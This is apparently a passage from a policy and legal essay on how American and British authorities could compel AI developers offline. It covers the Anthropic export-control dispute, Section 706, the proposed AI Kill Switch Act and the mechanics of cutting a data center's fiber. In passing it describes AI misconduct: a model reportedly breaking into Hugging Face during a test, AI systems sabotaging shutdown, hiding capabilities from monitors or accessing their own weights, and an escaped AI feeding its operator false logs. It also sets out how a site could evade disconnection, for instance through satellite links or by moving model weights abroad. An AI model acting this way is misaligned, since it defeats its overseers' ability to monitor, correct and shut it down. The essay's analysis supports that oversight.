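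Anthropic's one technical change was to train a new classifier, a small AI system that checks requests and answers. Anthropic says it blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests from customers doing ordinary programming. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found them extraordinarily strong. If that judgment included the old safeguards, the researchers can't have been very worried about the jailbreak.

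The company also promised to:

- give government partners earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards before release;
- tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse;
- set aside staff and computing power for joint research on AI security;
- work toward a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Anthropic had been testing models with the government for nearly two years, and it acknowledged that these commitments combined existing work with new proposals. They were a small concession for a company that had called on 10 June for mandatory outside testing. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce".

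The Pentagon dispute is a useful comparison because it involved the same government putting pressure on the same company. Federal contracts bring in less than 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026), so the company could withstand losing them, although the blacklisting also put off some private customers. Giving in would have meant abandoning two limits that Anthropic had publicly defended. It refused and went to court. Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) reports that a district court largely sided with the company in August, a divided appeals panel upheld the blacklisting in September, and Anthropic then asked the full court to rehear the case.

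In June the potential loss was much larger than in February, and the demand was much smaller. Continued refusal would have kept Anthropic's best model off the market indefinitely, and reopening it without permission would have risked prosecution. Complying required a classifier and some promises. Anthropic's behavior in both disputes fits the test of comparing the expected loss with the burden of complying, but there are only two cases, and the February dispute involved no threat of criminal charges.

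### Ordering the developer or ordering its carriers

No carrier could have enforced the June order as Lutnick wrote it. A carrier sees encrypted traffic going to Anthropic's addresses and can't tell a request to Fable 5 from one to Opus 4.8. Blocking those addresses would have taken every Anthropic model offline and harmed American businesses far more. Carriers could perhaps have exempted approved organizations, as Iran's state carrier did, but they couldn't have made exceptions by model or by an employee's nationality.

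A letter to Anthropic also covered sales through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. Carriers could not have blocked Fable 5 there without disrupting unrelated businesses, but Anthropic could withdraw the model from all three platforms itself. The government did not need to find every fiber route into every data center, so it did not risk overlooking a link like the one that brought McColo back online.

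The order worked quickly because Anthropic chose to obey it. The company said it disagreed but complied, which is unsurprising for an American business facing criminal penalties. If it had refused, Lutnick's letter would not have stopped any traffic. The government would have had to prosecute the company or seek an injunction on a contestable legal theory while foreigners kept using Fable 5. Carriers can stop the traffic without the developer's consent if the government finds all of them and they obey.

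Full compliance is also hard to check. Anyone with an account could confirm that Fable 5 was gone from the public menu. But the order also forbade foreign employees from using it inside the company, and an outsider could not easily have seen whether any still were. Disconnecting the data center would not have solved this, because an employee inside the building could still have used the model over the local network.

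The two methods differ most when the government's concern is the model's own behavior. Lutnick was worried about who might use Fable 5, and Anthropic could refuse to serve those people. If a model were sending traffic out of the data center against its developer's wishes, ordering the developer to stop it would achieve little, since the developer would already be trying. Carriers could block that traffic even though they can't tell which model sent it.

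## American and British powers to order a disconnection, in force and proposed

The US government needs legal authority to order carriers to block an AI developer's traffic. Officials and scholars usually cite Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, which gives the president emergency powers over communications. Congress wrote it for radio and telephone networks, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers the internet. Even under a broad reading, a president would have to proclaim a threat of war before using it to shut down a data center's fiber links in peacetime.

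### Radio in an emergency, wire in a war

Section 706, printed in the U.S. Code's *Title 47—Telecommunications § 606*, has separate rules for radio and wire.

| | Radio, subsection (c) | Wire, subsection (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | War, a threat of war, a public peril or disaster, another national emergency, or the need to preserve US neutrality | A state or threat of war involving the United States |
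| What the president may close | Radio stations, and devices usable as navigational aids beyond five miles | Any facility or station for wire communication |
| Duration | No fixed limit | At most six months after the war or threat ends |
| Compensation | For government use or control | For government use or control |

The president can also suspend the rules of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American carriers, or let a government department take over the equipment. The government must pay for equipment it uses or controls. An owner who rejects the amount offered gets 75% of it and can sue for more. But the section provides no payment for equipment that the government merely closes. A carrier could argue that the closure took its property, for which the Constitution requires compensation. That argument would be harder for a developer that only rents the carrier's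 fiber. A bill that Rep. Eshoo's office summarized in *Preventing Unwarranted Communications Shutdowns Act* would have compensated both carriers and their customers, but Congress did not pass it.

Congress probably can no longer end the wire power early by concurrent resolution, a vote of both houses that the president cannot veto, though the statute provides for it. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a similar device because it let Congress change people's legal rights without sending a bill to the president.

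The radio power's reference to navigation dates from 1951. *Building Cyber Walls* (West 2021) recounts that an Air Force general told Congress the military wanted to silence transmitters that enemy aircraft or missiles could home in on. A radio industry witness warned that a loose definition of "device" would include electric razors and oil heaters, so Congress added the five-mile limit. It also limited the power over devices to frequencies of up to 100,000 megacycles. The light in a fiber-optic cable has a frequency roughly 2,000 times higher, and missiles cannot home in on it. The radio power could therefore take away a data center's satellite dish or microwave link, but not its fiber.

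Mobile phone towers are radio stations, however. In JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025), the telecom lawyer Frederick Joyce warns that a president could declare an emergency and shut down every licensed mobile network in the country. Franklin Roosevelt used Section 706 to issue an order on the use and control of radio stations three days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, although Joyce writes that no president has ever used it.

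Joyce points out that a president could tell mobile companies to stop carrying certain content or lose their networks. The largest of these companies also sell fiber connections, so a similar threat might get them to drop an AI developer even though the radio power does not cover fiber. The developer would have a good case against such a threat, because the Supreme Court held unanimously in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not coerce companies into punishing or suppressing someone else's speech.

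### Fiber links, private backbones and chips

Congress defined wire communication broadly in the FCC's *Communications Act 1934* (1934). The definition covers sending signals of all kinds by "wire, cable, or other like connection", together with the facilities and apparatus incidental to sending them. A fiber-optic cable fits that wording.

The wire power probably covers a private backbone too. Congress added that power in January 1942, after the House committee responsible for communications recommended it in *Powers of President with Respect to Wire Communications Systems* (1941). The committee noted that companies in other lines of business, which were not public carriers, owned thousands of miles of wire. It argued that the president needed to be able to act without negotiating with so many owners individually. An AI company with its own fiber is in much the same position as those owners.

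Officials in George W. Bush's administration also read the power broadly. The Brennan Center's *New Documents Illuminate the President's Secret, Unchecked Emergency Powers* (2022) reports on files from a review of secret draft orders that presidents keep ready for a crisis. In one note, an official described the power as "broader than common carriers" under the FCC's jurisdiction. The review covered at least one existing draft based on Section 706, and the administration seems to have added three more. The drafts remain secret, so it is unclear whether any would suit an order against a single company.

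The power is less likely to reach the computers that run AI models. A router at the edge of a data center is incidental to transmission because it forwards traffic, but a chip running a model is at one end of the communication. The president could probably order the chips disconnected from the network, but not switched off.

It is also unclear whether the president could order anything milder than a closure. Opderbeck's *Does the Communications Act of 1934 contain a hidden Internet kill switch?* quotes a Senate committee report on a 2010 cybersecurity bill. The committee understood that the president could take over wire communications and "shut a network down". It doubted that he could order carriers to block one piece of malicious traffic, or order a company outside the communications sector to protect its own network. On that view, a president could cut an AI developer's links but could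 not order it to withdraw one model.

West, an Army lawyer who worked at US Cyber Command, argues that Section 706 does not cover the internet. Congress passed it in 1934, decades before the internet existed, and left the word "systems" out of the radio power because members did not want a president to be able to shut down entire telephone and radio systems. The FCC has usually classified internet access as an "information service" outside the rules for telephone companies, and a federal appeals court rejected its latest attempt to change this in January 2025. West reasons that if the FCC has no rules for the internet, the president has none to suspend.

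These arguments are stronger against a national shutdown than against an order to cut off one company, because closing the links to a few buildings would not shut down a system. West also concentrates on the radio power, because most cyberattacks do not amount to war. Under the wire power, closing a facility is a separate option from suspending the rules, so the president could close one even where no rules exist. The wire power probably covers a data center's fiber, including fiber the developer owns, but the few court decisions on Section 706 do not settle the question.

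### Proclaiming a threat of war

The Communications Act does not define war. Matthew Conaty, a researcher and former FCC lawyer, looks for limits in *How terminological ambiguities in Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934*, published by CERL, a University of Pennsylvania center on the rule of law. He finds few court decisions, most of them about a century old and very deferential to the president. Woodrow Wilson took over the country's telephone and telegraph systems in 1918 under an earlier law. When South Dakota challenged him, the Supreme Court said that judges could not review a mere abuse of that power.

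Thompson (2011), in *Not Like an Egyptian*, expects that a president could make the necessary proclamation in the right political climate, and notes that the Pentagon had just declared that a cyberattack can be an act of war. A war unrelated to the developer might also be enough, such as the one with Iran, which the United States attacked in February 2026. Section 706 does not require a closed facility to have any connection with the enemy, only that the president deem the closure necessary for national security and defense.

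During an actual war, the president can also order carriers to give some traffic priority over the rest. Conaty worries that a president could use this power to slow the data centers of disfavored platforms. Carriers might prefer such an order, because Section 706 expressly protects them from liability for giving priority but not for closing a line.

Courts today might defer less than they did in 1919. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court stopped Harry Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War because no statute allowed it. Lawyers still judge such claims using Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion, in which he wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized an action and weakest when the action goes against Congress's wishes, with a "zone of twilight" where Congress has done neither. Thompson puts a takeover of internet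 infrastructure under Section 706 in the strongest category, while West puts an internet shutdown in the twilight zone, close to the weakest.

Which of them is right depends on how the president uses the power. Disconnecting a developer whose systems were helping a foreign army would be close to what Congress had in mind in 1942. Using the power to win an argument with an American company would not fit that purpose, and proclaiming a threat of war to do so would look like a pretext. The president could not easily rely on the role of commander in chief either. West argues that this role does not extend to targeting Americans' property and private networks at home.

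### Free speech and the WeChat order

The First Amendment would limit any of these powers. In September 2020, the Commerce Department used a different emergency statute to bar American companies from providing hosting, content delivery, transit or peering for WeChat, a Chinese messaging app. It announced similar bans for TikTok. These bans are probably the closest the executive branch has come, on its own authority, to making carriers drop a single online service.

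Courts blocked the bans before carriers had to act. A judge in California suspended the WeChat order within two days of its announcement because many Chinese Americans had no real substitute for the app and the order raised serious questions under the First Amendment. In the TikTok cases, judges found that the statute probably did not allow the government to restrict the exchange of information and personal messages.

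In January 2025, the Supreme Court upheld a law that barred app stores and hosting companies from serving TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The law covers only apps controlled by foreign adversaries, so a president could not use it against an American developer.

An AI developer's customers could make the same kind of claim as WeChat's users, since many of them use a chatbot to find information and write. They would not have to show that the chatbot's answers are anyone's speech. The government would have a stronger case if it acted because a model was breaking into other companies' machines, a reason unrelated to anyone's opinions. Even then, a judge might ask why the government had not blocked only the model's outbound traffic.

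### Standard Operating Procedure 303

The US government already has a procedure, Standard Operating Procedure 303, for telling mobile carriers to shut off service. After bombs exploded on London's transport system in July 2005, American authorities switched off mobile service in four New York tunnels without telling the carriers or the public beforehand. *Termination of Cellular Networks During Emergency Situations*, by NSTAC, a committee that advises the president on telecommunications, describes the disorder that followed. The committee recommended a single channel for such decisions, and the government approved the procedure in March 2006.

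Under the procedure, a state's homeland security adviser or the federal Department of Homeland Security decides to shut off service, either in one place such as a tunnel or across a metropolitan area. A federal coordinating center then asks questions to check that the shutdown is necessary, authenticates the decision and notifies the carriers. A similar process restores service.

The public knows this outline mainly from NSTAC. EPIC, a privacy group, asked for the full text in July 2012, the year after San Francisco's transit agency cut off mobile service in four stations for three hours to disrupt a protest. Homeland Security replied that it could find no such document. EPIC sued and won in 2013, but an appeals court ruled in February 2015 that the department could withhold "much if not all" of the procedure, according to Justia's *Electronic Privacy Info. v. DHS* (2015). It accepted that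 publication could endanger lives during an emergency. That July, three years after EPIC's request, the department released a redacted version without a full account of when officials would use the procedure. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2016.

The procedure would do little against an AI developer, because it could cut off phone service around a data center but not the fiber that carries customers' requests. NSTAC's account describes how carriers confirm that an order is genuine, but it does not identify a law that would force an unwilling carrier to comply. A government that wanted to cut off several fiber carriers at once would still need a similar procedure, because carriers would have to check that an unexpected order was real.

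### Revoking a carrier's license

The FCC can also revoke a carrier's permission to operate, but the process is slow. In April 2020, several federal agencies asked the FCC to revoke the permission of China Telecom's American subsidiary on national security grounds. The FCC did so in October 2021, about 18 months later, and gave the company 60 days to stop the services the permission covered. An appeals court upheld the decision in December 2022. China Telecom could still route wholesale internet traffic through its American equipment, because that business did not require the revoked permission.

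An AI developer that sells no telecom service has no such permission to lose. The FCC could revoke its carriers' permissions instead, but that would harm millions of other customers and might not affect the developer's internet traffic, just as revoking China Telecom's permission did not affect that company's internet traffic.

### Britain's section 132

A British minister can act faster and on weaker grounds. Under section 132 of the Communications Act 2003, the Secretary of State can direct Ofcom, the communications regulator, which must then suspend or restrict a provider's right to run networks or services. The minister must have reasonable grounds to believe that this is necessary to protect public safety or public health, or in the interests of national security. The power does not require a war or declared emergency, and the suspension can last indefinitely. A provider that keeps operating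 commits an offense and faces a fine.

Section 132 applies to companies that carry signals and to those that provide related facilities. A chatbot's developer does not clearly fit either description, so the minister would probably have to act through its carriers. A direction can apply only to particular networks or services, so Ofcom could perhaps forbid a carrier to serve one data center without restricting the rest of its business. The developer could ask the High Court to review the direction, but British judges usually give ministers wide latitude on national security.

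Like Section 706, this power covers only network connections. A proposed amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill deals with shutting down the data centers themselves. A minister with that power could stop research inside a data center as well as service to customers.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

American lawmakers have tried before to define emergency powers more clearly. The 2010 bill covered by the Senate committee's report would have let the president declare a cyberspace emergency and isolate critical infrastructure for 30 days, or up to 120 with the approval of Congress. Critics called it an internet kill switch. Its sponsors replied that the president already had wider powers under Section 706 and that the bill would restrain them. Homeland Security had told Congress much the same about the existing law. The bill failed, so the law remained unclear.

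Representative Ted Lieu's bill H.R. 9917, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), in a text dated 13 July, would require AI companies to keep the means to shut down their own systems and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to use it. It gives the secretary no power over carriers.

The bill covers a company that meets three conditions:

- It operates an AI system whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing, at the market price of cloud services.
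- It offers that system to others, for example through a website or a programming interface.
- It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year.

A cloud company that sells access to another developer's model could also meet these conditions, but a laboratory that used its AI only for its own research would not, however powerful the system was. The secretary would have to update the definitions by rule within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after that, so the government could close this gap, but not immediately.

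Before giving an emergency order, the secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, then determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. Covered incidents include an AI system sabotaging a lawful shutdown instruction, hiding its capabilities or behavior from a monitor, or engaging in unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million in economic damage. They also include any "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for instance by accessing its own weights without authorization.

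The bill's definition of losing control is very broad, since AI models often do small things that nobody intended. The requirement that an order be proportionate would be the main limit on a secretary who wanted to use the power aggressively. But the bill would not cover a developer whose AI was doing the research its managers wanted, however alarming the government found that research. A narrow jailbreak like the one behind the June 2026 order would probably not be covered either, unless it led to serious harm or the model started pursuing goals of its own.

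Incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" do not count. The OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, so OpenAI could have claimed this exemption. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which hardly describes a test that reaches another company's servers. But it does not define "other structured testing", and a company's lawyers would presumably rely on that phrase.

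The secretary could order a company to stop running a model, cut off all its users or particular accounts, or shut the system down. An order to stop running the model would halt AI research inside the data center, which no carrier could do by cutting the connection. The company would have to preserve the weights, notify users as far as practicable and confirm that it had complied. The department would verify compliance through audits, system data or an on-site inspection.

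A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the secretary would have five days to answer. Silence would count as a refusal. The company could also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days. The request would not suspend the order, and nothing in the bill would automatically suspend it during the court case, so the company would have to stay offline unless the judges intervened.

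Defying an emergency order could bring a fine of up to $20 million a day, ten times the maximum for other violations. But the department would first have to give notice and an opportunity for a hearing, and the fine is small for a large developer. The developer in the earlier example, which loses $100 million for each day offline, would save $80 million a day by ignoring the order and paying the maximum fine. Under the bill, the attorney general could also ask a federal court for an injunction, which is a more serious threat because managers who defied the court could be jailed for contempt.

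### One developer, tonight

Suppose the president wants to take this developer's data centers offline tonight. The country is at peace, and the developer has refused to pause its research, but its AI has not harmed anyone. The president could declare a national emergency immediately, but in peacetime that would grant power only over radio, not fiber. Standard Operating Procedure 303 would not cover fiber either, and revoking a license would take more than a year. Even if Congress had passed the AI Kill Switch Act, refusing to pause research would not count as a covered incident.

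The government could send an export-control letter like the one Anthropic received in June within hours, but it would have to go to court if the developer ignored it. The soundest route is therefore to go to court first, as the Federal Trade Commission did against 3FN. A federal judge can sign a temporary order without hearing the other side, for up to 14 days, and can extend it once for good cause. Government lawyers might get the order in a day if they already had their evidence. But the judge would ask which law the developer had broken, and refusing to pause research is probably not illegal, so the case would most likely fail.

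The president could cut the fiber fastest by proclaiming a threat of war and ordering the carriers to close the links under Section 706. Officials could adapt an existing draft and send the carriers their orders the same night. Many carriers would probably obey before their lawyers had studied the order. A company that refused would risk a fine of only $5,000, but a person who willfully disobeyed could go to prison for a year.

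The next morning, the developer would ask a judge to suspend the order. It would argue that there was no threat of war, that Section 706 does not cover the internet and that the president was silencing a lawful service. The judge might defer to the president on the threat of war, as the Supreme Court did in 1919, but the government would have to win on all three points. The WeChat case suggests a judge could act within two days, although the users in that case had sued weeks before the government published the details of its ban.

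The prospect of quick relief from a court would weaken the threat. Two days offline would cost the developer $200 million, while complying would cost $5 billion, so it would do better to refuse and sue. Only a developer that expected to lose in court and stay offline for more than 50 days would have reason to give in. The president would have a better chance of stopping something the developer needed to do that night, such as sending its model's weights abroad, but only if the carriers cut every usable link before the transfer finished.

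## What it would take to cut the fiber links of an AI data center

Even with clear legal authority, the government would have to find every link into the developer's data centers and get somebody to cut it. Microsoft's Fairwater sites are a good test case because the company has published a fair amount about how it connects them. The first is in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin. The second, near Atlanta, began operating in October 2025. According to GeekWire, the two are roughly 700 miles and five states apart.

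Microsoft designed each site to join hundreds of thousands of AI chips into one cluster. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes a dedicated long-distance network, the AI WAN (wide area network), that links Atlanta to Wisconsin, to older AI supercomputers and to the company's other data centers around the world. Microsoft laid some of the fiber for this private backbone and converted other fiber it had acquired years earlier, according to its *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*.

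### Finding the buildings

Sites this large are easy to find. The Wisconsin one covers 315 acres and has three buildings totaling 1.2 million square feet, according to Microsoft's *Inside the world’s most powerful AI datacenter*. Village trustees have approved plans for 15 more Microsoft data centers in Mount Pleasant, nine along Durand Avenue and six along International Drive, TMJ4 reported. The Atlanta site is on a campus near Fayetteville that the newspaper AJC (2025) put at 7 million square feet.

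It is harder to learn which buildings run a particular developer's models. Microsoft's AI data centers serve OpenAI, Microsoft's own AI teams and other customers, and the AI WAN lets the company move jobs between sites to keep the chips busy, so a list of buildings might be out of date within days. Rental contracts would help identify the buildings, but Ramzanali told senators that nondisclosure agreements hide the details of many data center deals. Investigators could get a subpoena, but that would take time.

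A state would also have to look for sites much smaller than those used for training. The Brown University white paper *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) points out that running a model takes far less computing than training it. The places that could run a model are therefore more numerous and less visible than those that could train it.

### Finding the fiber

Microsoft says it has deployed 120,000 miles of fiber for the AI WAN. This total is a poor guide to the number of cable routes, because companies usually count each strand of glass separately. One 700-mile cable with 144 strands would count as about 100,000 miles of fiber.

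Microsoft's two announcements about the Atlanta site don't name the carriers along those routes or give the number of fiber entrances to the buildings. A site this expensive almost certainly has several, so that one accidental cut during digging can't take it offline. Converge Digest, a trade publication, describes fiber trunks from Wisconsin toward Chicago and Minneapolis but cites no document.

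Construction permits would reveal only some of the cable routes. According to a Village of Mount Pleasant notice about another company's fiber project, the village issues permits for work on its own land and rights-of-way, while the county and the state handle work along their roads. Work within a utility easement, a strip of land where utilities have a right to build, needs no village permit. Investigators would have to search the records of three levels of government and could still miss a cable. They could also miss a link inside a cable they had found, because its owner can lease spare strands to Microsoft without digging.

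The outer edge of Microsoft's network is much better documented. PeeringDB, a public register that network operators use, lists the internet exchanges where the company connects to other networks. But an exchange can be hundreds of miles from the data center whose traffic passes through it, so the register doesn't help much with isolating one building.

Microsoft's engineers presumably have a complete list of the links, since they have to maintain them. Asking Microsoft for the list would be much faster than searching permits, but if the company were hostile, the request would also give it time to prepare.

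### Why outside carriers are the wrong target

The government could still send its orders to the carriers. But Microsoft exchanges traffic with more than 4,000 networks at over 175 locations, and it keeps traffic on its own network for as much of the journey as possible. In Microsoft's example, traffic from a user in London to a service in Tokyo enters its network in London and stays on it through France, the Middle East and India.

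A request from Madrid to a model in Wisconsin would probably enter Microsoft's network in Europe. It might cross the Atlantic on MAREA, a cable from Bilbao to Virginia Beach that Microsoft lists among its routes, and then continue on Microsoft's fiber to the data center, so no American access provider would handle it.

To stop such requests at the edge, the government would need thousands of networks, many of them foreign, to refuse Microsoft's traffic. This would also cut off Microsoft's email, its office software and every business that rents its cloud. The two Fairwater sites could still exchange data, because traffic between Microsoft's data centers never uses the public internet.

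The order therefore has to go to Microsoft, which controls both the buildings and the backbone. This gives the American government something like the advantage Iran had with its state carrier, but only at Microsoft's sites and only if Microsoft obeys.

### Where Microsoft would make the cut

Microsoft divides its cloud network into layers. Each data center has an internal network, and a regional gateway connects all the data centers in one area. A wide area network then connects the regions, and an edge network connects them to outside networks.

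A cut at the edge would stop requests from the public internet but might miss private lines. Large customers can lease direct connections into Microsoft's network, and Microsoft planned to offer ports of 400 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) at some locations from 2026. A cut at the regional gateway would also take neighboring data centers and their unrelated customers offline. The best place to make the cut is at the data center, where engineers would have to shut down the links to the gateway and the AI WAN, as well as any outside carrier's line.

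Agents would also have to cut all the cables at the same time. Microsoft describes software that monitors its network for fiber cuts, hardware failures and sabotage, and recovers from them automatically. If agents cut nine cables out of ten, the software could move traffic to the tenth without any employee deciding to defy the order. McColo, by contrast, had to find the connection that had been missed before it could use it.

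If Microsoft cooperated, it could probably isolate a site within hours. Its staff would need to confirm that the order was genuine, move other customers' work and check their network diagrams. Engineers who shut the last link remotely would also lose their own access to the site, so colleagues in the building would have to restore the connection.

If Microsoft refused to comply with the order, government agents would do better to disconnect the fibers inside the building than to dig up the road. Every outside fiber ends at equipment inside, probably in a few rooms. But without the company's diagrams, agents would struggle to pick out those fibers, because most of the cables in the racks only connect machines within the site. They could unplug too few and leave the site online, or too many and stop work that the order was meant to spare.

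Checking whether the cut had worked would also require people on site. Researchers measured Iran's shutdowns by probing its networks from abroad, but outsiders can't probe a private backbone. A data center could appear offline from the public internet while still sending data to another Microsoft site.

### Radio and satellite

If the fiber were cut, the site could still connect through a satellite dish, a microwave antenna or a mobile phone, but these links carry far less data. Microsoft describes fiber connections of several hundred terabits per second (a terabit is 1,000 gigabits) for each data center in a region.

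Inspectors could look for antennas on the roof and grounds, but an employee could put a small dish on a neighbor's land and run a cable to it. The government could ask the satellite company to disable the dish, which would be easier than jamming the signal as Iran did. An American satellite company would have good reason to agree. Mobile carriers could disable the site's known phones and modems. Switching off the nearby towers would also disconnect unknown devices, but it would leave the neighborhood without mobile service.

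### Why partial cuts fail for text

It would be tempting to stop once the large links were gone. But an AI service that sells mostly text needs very little bandwidth. The rate in bits per second is

8 × tokens × bytes per token ÷ seconds.

A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, that takes up about four bytes in English. In October 2025, The Decoder reported that Google was processing 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month, or about 16 Gbit/s over a 30-day month. By May 2026 the number had passed 3.2 quadrillion, or about 40 Gbit/s, according to PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever*. Microsoft tells other networks to connect to it with 10 or 100 Gbit/s equipment. A single 100 Gbit/s link could carry all of Google's tokens using less than half its capacity.

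This calculation probably overstates the amount of text sent. The Decoder argues that Google's token count mostly reflects computing effort, and a model can process many tokens that never leave the data center. But the calculation also ignores busy hours and overhead. Every packet carries addresses and encryption data, and a service that sends its answer a few letters at a time may use far more bytes on this extra data than on text. If overhead multiplied the traffic by 20, Google's tokens would need about 800 Gbit/s, which a handful of fiber channels could still carry. A developer short of bandwidth could reduce the overhead by sending each answer in one piece.

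The table compares text with joint training, in which chips at different sites work on one model. It assumes that the model has a trillion parameters and that the sites must exchange two bytes for each, or two terabytes in total, after each round of work.

| Link speed | Tokens per second, before overhead | Time for one training exchange |
|---|---|---|
| 20 megabits per second, about what a satellite dish might send | 625,000 | 9 days |
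| 1 Gbit/s | 31 million | 4.4 hours |
| 100 Gbit/s | 3.1 billion | 2 minutes 40 seconds |
| 1 petabit per second (a million Gbit/s) | 31 trillion | 0.016 seconds |

Even the satellite dish could send 1,250 answers of 500 tokens every second, or 108 million a day. If overhead made each answer take twenty times as much data, the dish could still send about five million a day. The developer would reserve this capacity for its best-paying customers and drop pictures first, since a three-megabyte photo uses as many bytes as 750,000 tokens. It would still lose money, but much less than the lost bandwidth suggests.

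A dish would be a poor way to smuggle out the model, though. At 20 megabits per second, sending a one-terabyte file of weights would take more than four and a half days, instead of 80 seconds over fiber. A government worried mainly about the weights could therefore achieve much of its aim by cutting the fiber first and searching for dishes afterwards.

### Training across several sites

Joint training is much easier to stop. Mark Russinovich, the technology chief of Microsoft's cloud business, explains in *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* that each chip works on a slice of the data and then shares its results with all the others. The chips have to update the model together, so a single slow link can hold up the rest.

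If the chips compute for ten seconds before each exchange in the table, a link of one petabit per second adds almost no delay. A 100 Gbit/s link would be more than enough for all of Google's text, but the chips would wait 160 seconds after every ten seconds of work and sit idle 94% of the time.

On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Scott Guthrie, who runs Microsoft's cloud business, described a "one petabit network" that would connect neighboring Fairwater sites, with the AI WAN continuing to the Wisconsin sites. He did not give a speed for the long-distance connection. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in the same conversation that a training job could combine all the sites. Google has also been moving toward training across sites, and SemiAnalysis expected it to be capable of enormous training runs across several campuses in 2025.

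Researchers are trying to make joint training across sites work over slower links. Machines inside a cluster exchange data at 400 Gbit/s or more with delays of a few microseconds, according to *Distributed Training using an Intelligent Network* (2026), while long-distance links have far less bandwidth and delays of tens or hundreds of milliseconds. The paper proposes that each site send its model out once and that equipment in the network copy it for the other sites. Similar equipment would combine the copies sent to each site before they reached that site's link.

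Sites can also exchange results less often. If they computed for 1,000 seconds between exchanges, the same 160-second wait would leave the chips idle only 14% of the time, although the model might learn less from each round. In a few years, a partial cut that would stop joint training today might only slow it. A complete cut would still stop joint training, but each site could keep training a model on its own chips.

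Low-bandwidth links cause less trouble when sites share the work of answering customers. If one site starts a conversation and another takes over, the second site needs the intermediate results the model has computed from the text so far. It can receive them over the network or recompute them from the text. *When Does Distributed AI Inference Need More Wide-Area Bandwidth?* (2026) calculates that, for a model with 70 billion parameters, sending them is faster only if the link provides 74 to 111 Gbit/s for each stream of work, or 9 to 14 Gbit/s if the model uses a more compact design. On a slower link, the developer can send the text and let the second site recompute the results, which uses more chip time but still gives the customer an answer.

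### One site and a whole service

Isolating both Fairwater sites would not take OpenAI or Microsoft's Copilot offline. Microsoft had more than 60 regions for AI in late 2025, many of them abroad, and a developer can also rent computing from other companies. When one site is cut off, the service can send its customers' requests to other sites until those sites run out of spare chips.

Suppose the developer in the earlier example serves its customers from 20 equal sites that together run at 90% of capacity. If the government cuts off two sites, the other 18 can still serve every customer. If it cuts off ten, the rest can handle only five-ninths of the demand. Assuming sales fall in proportion, the developer loses about $44 million a day instead of $100 million. The cutoff would then have to last more than 112 days, rather than 50, before complying became cheaper. The developer could hold out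 longer by turning away free users first.

The last few sites would be the hardest to cut off. American agents can't enter a data center in Ireland or Japan, so the U.S. government would have to ask the governments there for help or order an American host to cut the links at its own sites abroad. A foreign government might refuse, especially if its hospitals and ministries used the service.

Cutting fiber at home can also disconnect other customers. Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer* describes the Atlanta site as built specifically for advanced AI rather than for a mixture of cloud work, so cutting its fiber would affect few businesses unrelated to AI. In an ordinary cloud region, the developer's machines may share links with those of banks and retailers. Microsoft could switch off the developer's machines there and leave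 everyone else's running. For a service spread across shared clouds, ordering the hosts to shut it off is therefore better than trying to cut fiber.

### The fifth of six rungs

Colgan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about a different emergency, an AI that has escaped its operator's control. They arrange the possible responses as a ladder and put compelled disconnection near the top.

| Rung | Response | Who would act | Why it might fail |
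|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detection and monitoring | Developer, deployer | The AI hides its activity, or nobody watches closely enough |
| 2 | Voluntary disconnection and canceling of passwords or other credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The AI has credentials that nobody knows about |
| 3 | Shutting down the model | Developer | Copies already run on machines the developer doesn't control |
| 4 | Shutting down the facility | Data center operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
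| 5 | Compelled network disconnection | Transit providers, internet exchanges, operators of shared data centers | There are many companies to reach, one missed path is a problem, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| 6 | Cutting grid power | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the AI uses computers abroad |

The objections to the fifth rung are sound for a building that rents its connections from many carriers. A site on a private backbone is different because the company that would shut down the facility on the fourth rung also controls most of the links. If it cooperates, the government hardly needs to compel anyone else. If it refuses, a court could order it to shut the facility down, though the white paper acknowledges that this would take time. Compelled disconnection makes most sense when the government wants the computers isolated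 but still running, perhaps to preserve evidence or avoid destroying a customer's work.

Most of the white paper is about the sixth rung. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut a data center's power quickly. They also cite two recent events in which data centers lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power.

That second problem may not apply to Fairwater's Atlanta site. Microsoft chose a location with very reliable grid power and, to save money, left out on-site generators and battery backup for the AI chips. A power cut there should stop the chips almost immediately, so cutting the power would be physically much simpler than finding every fiber, although the legal obstacles would remain.

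The developer in the white paper's main example also differs from the one in this hypothetical dispute. In the example, a mid-sized firm licenses a model, adapts it for cyber operations and runs it in a rented data center. The AI breaks into a few hundred organizations and gives the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The original developer can't shut the AI down because it doesn't control the adapted version or the hardware. A developer that refuses to pause its research knows where its models run and can stop them. The white paper lists unwillingness as one reason the earlier rungs might fail, but a court can fine or jail an unwilling manager.

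### RAND's study of a global shutdown

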